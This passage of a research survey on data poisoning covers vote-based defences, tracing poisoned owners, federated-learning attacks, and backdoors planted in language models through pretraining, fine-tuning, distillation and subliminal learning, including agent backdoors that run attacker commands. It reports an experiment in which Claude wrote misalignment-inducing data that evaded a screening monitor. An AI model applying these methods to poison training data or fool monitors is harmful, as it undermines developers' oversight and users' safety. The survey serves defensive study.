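With 20 owners and p = 20%, the vote can withstand seven corrupted owners. The theorem assumes that honest models make independent errors, which is optimistic because some inputs are hard for all of them.

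The loss of accuracy was modest in one direct comparison on CIFAR-10, where the vote was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on all the data and 54.0% for a single owner's model. All of these models started from a pretrained network. Training one of the neural networks was 39 times faster than with an existing secure protocol, because the owners did most of the work outside the protocol. However, each prediction is slower because every model has to classify the input.

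### Tracing the poison afterwards

If the parties train a single model together, they may discover the poison only when the model makes a suspicious mistake. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to trace one such mistake back to the parties responsible without revealing anyone's data.

During training, the servers save compressed gradients for every example at several checkpoints. When someone reports a misclassified input, the servers compute its gradient with the wrong label and measure how closely each training example's gradient aligns with it. Poisoned examples should score highly because they pushed the model towards the mistake. Each owner's score is the average over its highest-scoring examples (32 in the CIFAR-10 tests), because averaging over the owner's whole dataset would hide a small amount of poison.

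An older approach approximately removes each owner's data from the model in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This can fail when two owners hold the same poison, because removing one owner's data leaves the other copy in place. Gradient similarity avoids this problem because the direction of an example's gradient at a given checkpoint is the same however many copies there are.

Rose and colleagues tested both methods with ten owners on CIFAR-10. They set the thresholds so that, when the mistake was ordinary, the methods accused an honest owner about 0.1% of the time. The table shows the share of corrupted owners that each method accused.

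| Attack | UTrace, 1 corrupted | UTrace, 4 corrupted | Removal, 1 corrupted | Removal, 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Same backdoor with added label noise | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Subpopulation attack | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| *Witches' Brew* | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

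UTrace is reliable for backdoors with false labels but misses most corrupted owners in clean-label attacks, especially when several owners share the poison. Its rankings can still help investigators decide whom to examine first. For *Witches' Brew*, a corrupted owner always had the highest score, even when no score crossed the threshold for an accusation. The ranking alone wouldn't justify an accusation, because some owner ranks first even when poisoning didn't cause the model's mistake.

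Preparing the gradients under encryption took 374 hours for CIFAR-10 with the faster protocol, and 1,372 hours with one that also protects against servers that deviate from it. Each trace then took between 44 seconds and about four minutes on a local network. The method also depends on someone noticing a mistake and reporting it honestly.

### Federated learning in practice

The 2022 equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, described in the first section, shows that poisoned data can do as much damage as false gradients in federated systems that fit a personal model to each party. Yet Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues found in the same year that realistic shares of compromised clients do little damage in practice. The results are compatible because the theorem compares two methods available to a corrupted party, while the experiments concern how many parties an attacker could plausibly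 corrupt. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) cites earlier estimates that a successful attack typically requires about 20% of the clients, which would be 200,000 phones in a network of a million. It also cites several studies in which data poisoning barely lowered the shared model's accuracy.

In a small group, each compromised party is a larger share of the total. One of eight hospitals is 12.5% of the parties, and two are 25%, although breaking into two hospitals may be harder than infecting many phones. Low damage to overall accuracy is also weak evidence against backdoors, which leave accuracy almost unchanged.

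Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, benchmark 15 attacks and 17 defences. They observe that earlier studies usually tested these in isolation and under inconsistent conditions. Crude attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of an update, fail against robust aggregation rules such as the coordinate-wise median. More recent attacks send updates that stay within the spread of honest ones, as the corrupted parties do in the coin example.

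One of them, A Little Is Enough, shifts each coordinate of the update by z standard deviations from the honest mean. With 50 clients, ten of them corrupted, its formula gives z ≈ 0.25, so the false updates are closer to the mean than most honest ones. Another attack sends the most harmful update whose distance from every honest update is at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. Both can do more damage when honest parties differ more. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that differences between clients' data make poisoning easier and robust aggregation less effective.

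Most of the stronger attacks need the corrupted clients to coordinate, but Mouri and colleagues' attack, XFED, works without any communication between them. Each compromised device computes an honest update and shifts it in a fixed harmful direction, choosing the size of the shift from the sequence of shared models it has received. In tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defences and did more damage than six existing attacks. However, the attacker still has to infect a substantial share of the clients. XFED also sends false updates, so its success doesn't show that poisoned data alone would do as much harm. A trusted dataset on the server can help against such attacks, but federated learning is meant to avoid storing clients' data there.

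## Language models: when a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of text that its developer has gathered, mostly from the public web. This stage, called pretraining, uses the largest training sets, and anyone who publishes a web page may end up supplying part of the data without having agreed to.

If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the text, larger training sets protect the developer. Earlier experiments gave the attacker 0.1% of the text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger training set offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to publish.

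### 250 documents in 72 models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and used three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

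The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If every token is as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely options, the perplexity is 50. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

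With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and 500 documents also worked everywhere. With 100, the attack failed. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share λ | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% | 14,000 |
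| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The share of poisoned documents fell by a factor of 43 from the smallest training set to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

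### The same count in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula to these results, and by that formula the hundredfold increase adds only three or four poisoned examples to the requirement. (They warn that other formulas might fit about as well.)

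They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only with respect to the amount of clean data. Other training choices changed it a lot. In the sets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 cut the number needed from 90 to 20. In the pretraining tests, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because fewer training steps then included any poison. The figure of 250 is therefore a measurement for one behaviour under one training routine.

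The paper does not claim that these backdoors survive the full training of a commercial assistant, and in side tests they mostly didn't. Training on about 100 examples of the opposite behaviour (German questions answered in English) cut the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples nearly removed the backdoor in the pretrained model. But the researchers chose those examples knowing which behaviour to train away, and a real model owner would not know this.

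Souly and colleagues also do not settle whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a backdoor that makes a 13-billion-parameter model output gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to leak data.

### Why clean data hardly resist a backdoor

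In the earlier sections, the attacker had to poison a minimum share of the data to produce a target model. This result probably differs because training on clean data counteracts only changes that affect the model's behavior on clean inputs, and the trigger almost never occurs in those inputs.

Logistic regression shows how this works. Suppose we add a feature to the inputs that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. An example's contribution to the gradient for a weight is proportional to the matching feature, so clean examples contribute nothing to the gradient for the trigger's weight. Suppose we then change only that weight in a model trained on clean data. If we ignore the penalty, the clean gradient was zero before the change and is still zero afterwards, so the threshold τ for this target is zero.

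Only the penalty on large weights opposes the poisoned examples. Suppose the clean model gives an input a score of 5 in favour of the correct label, and the attacker wants the trigger to cancel that score. The trigger's weight has to reach −5, where the penalty ρ‖w‖² pulls it back towards zero with a strength of 10ρ. Each poisoned copy of the input, with the trigger and the wrong label, pulls the other way with a strength of 1/2, because at that point the model gives both labels a probability of 50%. With ρ = 0.5, ten poisoned examples balance the penalty, and an eleventh makes the model choose the wrong label. If there are enough clean examples to hold the other weights in place, adding more doesn't change how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. Ten examples are about 1% of a training set of 1,000 and 0.001% of a training set of a million.

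The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs is constant here only because the penalty weight ρ is constant. A learner that minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty in effect raises ρ in proportion to the amount of data, so the attacker again needs to poison a fixed share of the training set.

For language models this is only an interpretation, because Souly and colleagues measured the effect without deriving it, and a low τ doesn't guarantee that an attack on a neural network will succeed. Clean data may also have some effect on the backdoor, since triggered and ordinary inputs share weights in a network. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded.

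An attacker who wants more mistakes on ordinary inputs must counteract the clean data directly. In the earlier example of a logistic regression that misclassifies every clean point with a score of −1, the attacker needed 263 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, so doubling the clean data doubles the poison needed. The limits for malicious noise also still hold, because they concern the error on inputs drawn from the clean distribution. Triggered inputs are very rare in that distribution, so a model that fails on all of them has almost no error by this measure.

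### Replications and a harder test

Two later studies of fine-tuning support measuring poison by the number of examples rather than their share of the data, though they found very different numbers. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools, in 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the required success rate of 90%, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend as the poisoned share rose. However, the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so this is a much weaker test of whether the required number stays constant than one covering a hundredfold range.

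*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of a model fixed. A reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 in one with 7 billion, so the larger model was easier to poison, at least in this pair.

The hardest test so far uses agents that run commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When about 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, their best attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A single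 attempt succeeded 50.9% of the time. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five settings they tried. With 2,500 it never exceeded 1.4%. Runs with 50,000 documents and a rare trigger string gave a confusing picture:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
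| 1.7 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of documents nor their share predicts these results. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the same attack at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% in the largest model, so much of the difference between rows could be chance. How the documents were written made a large difference, since two designs with the same dose and the same kind of trigger succeeded on 92.7% and 3.2% of prompts.

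These experiments rule out 250 as a general figure, but they don't refute the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as clean data grows. Souly and colleagues tested a simpler behaviour and measured it right after pretraining, before any post-training could weaken it. Hu and colleagues, discussing related work, credit them with showing that such backdoors survive post-training, but the earlier paper explicitly left that question open. To settle whether an agent's backdoor also needs a constant number, someone would have to vary only the amount of clean text, using enough poisoned documents for the attack to work, and repeat each run several times.

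### When clean data help the attacker

In the work described so far, clean data have either hindered the attacker or made no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make the attack work.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, in reply to prompts containing a certain first name (the trigger). A "student" copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, never replied in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts with other names or no name, the student replied in German to 72.0% of test prompts containing the trigger name and to none of the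 others.

Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4.0% of the time. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

The effect isn't limited to subliminal learning:

| Experiment | What the percentages measure | Poison alone | With clean data |
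|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete names of birds | Answers in the manner of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on a grading test | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled MNIST digits | Marked digits of other classes read as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Misaligned answers are harmful or deceptive ones on subjects unrelated to the training data. The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time. All these rates are for inputs with the trigger, and the behaviour stayed rare without it.

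The proposed explanation is a ridge regression with two features, the task and the trigger. In the poisoned examples they always occur together, so the learner can attribute the trait to either. The task is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight for the same effect, so the penalty favours attributing the trait to the task. An ordinary chat prompt doesn't contain the task, so the trait never appears there. Clean examples change this because they contain the task without the trait, so the learner has to attribute the trait to the trigger.

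For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the student shows this fraction of the trait when the trigger appears in a chat:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The penalty acts like extra examples that don't show the trait, of which a have only the task and c have only the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 76%. With unlimited matched data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. With the same c, this limit is 25% for 500 poisoned examples and 50% for 1,500.

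The formula also predicts a peak when the total is fixed and the poisoned share varies. The peak is at about 50% poison for perfectly matched data and lower for worse matches, so the measured peak of 30% is plausible. But the formula can't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis.

In the German experiment, the effect depended on both the kind of clean data and the optimiser. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero, as did removing the names from the prompts. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the student never learned the backdoor. The tests show that an owner who checks a suspicious batch by training on it alone can get a falsely reassuring result. Apart from the digit classifier, though, the tests used two small models fine-tuned on data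 built for the purpose, so they don't show how often the effect arises by accident.

Clean data sometimes hinder a poisoning attack rather than help it, and Clarke and colleagues cite two cases. In one, subliminal learning nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. That fits the account above if no trigger separates the two sources, because the clean examples then contradict the poisoned ones. In the other, which fits the account less well, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers of every kind failed when less than about 5% of the human preference data were poisoned.

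### From teacher to student

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) asked whether poison in the teacher's training data reaches the student. The attacker might be a contractor who helps write the teacher's fine-tuning examples. They add poisoned examples only once, don't know either model's architecture and have no access to the distillation.

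Twenty-five poisoned examples, 0.25% of the teacher model's fine-tuning set, were enough to bias its answers on a chosen task, for instance by making it insert advertisements into summaries of product reviews. The teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time, and the student model distilled from it did so 76.9% of the time. When the attack targeted many tasks at once, the bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks that neither the attack nor the distillation had covered.

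Distillation probably makes the attack easier because it increases the share of biased examples. Only one in 400 of the teacher's training examples was poisoned, but if the teacher answers the student's training prompts as it answered the test prompts, about 70% of the student's examples for that task are biased. A student that favours the most common kind of answer would then become more biased than its teacher. Filters for unusual text, bias detectors and language models used as graders all failed to stop the attack.

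Traits can also pass through filtered data without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits in versions of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not, evidently because the remaining data still carried it.

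### Searching for data that pass a screen

Hypergradient methods are hard to apply to text because a word is either replaced or not, which leaves no small changes to differentiate. A real attacker may also be unable to differentiate through the training run or the owner's filter. The attacker can instead use trial and error, writing some data, training on them, checking the outcome and trying again.

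In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the task of writing fine-tuning examples that turn a small research model misaligned. The examples also had to get past a monitor resembling the ones with which Anthropic screens what it trains on. This is the two-level problem again. The attacker's risk is how far the trained model falls short of misalignment, and the monitor defines the allowed datasets. Claude had to guess each change to the data from earlier results, whereas metagradient descent would calculate it. After enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

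The game deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor it had to evade. An outsider would usually have to practise against a substitute, as in the earlier attacks on stand-in models. The monitor is also only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

Text can pass a filter even if nobody has searched for the filter's loopholes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training text built on the same false claims, only one of which made the trained model misaligned. Two automatic classifiers checked 400 samples from each dataset. They flagged at most 2.25% of any false-claim dataset as harmful, and flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The same classifiers flagged 75.8% and 95.5% of a set of bad medical advice, so they could recognise openly harmful text. The two kinds of false text differed in wording, but nothing in the wording showed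 which kind to discard.
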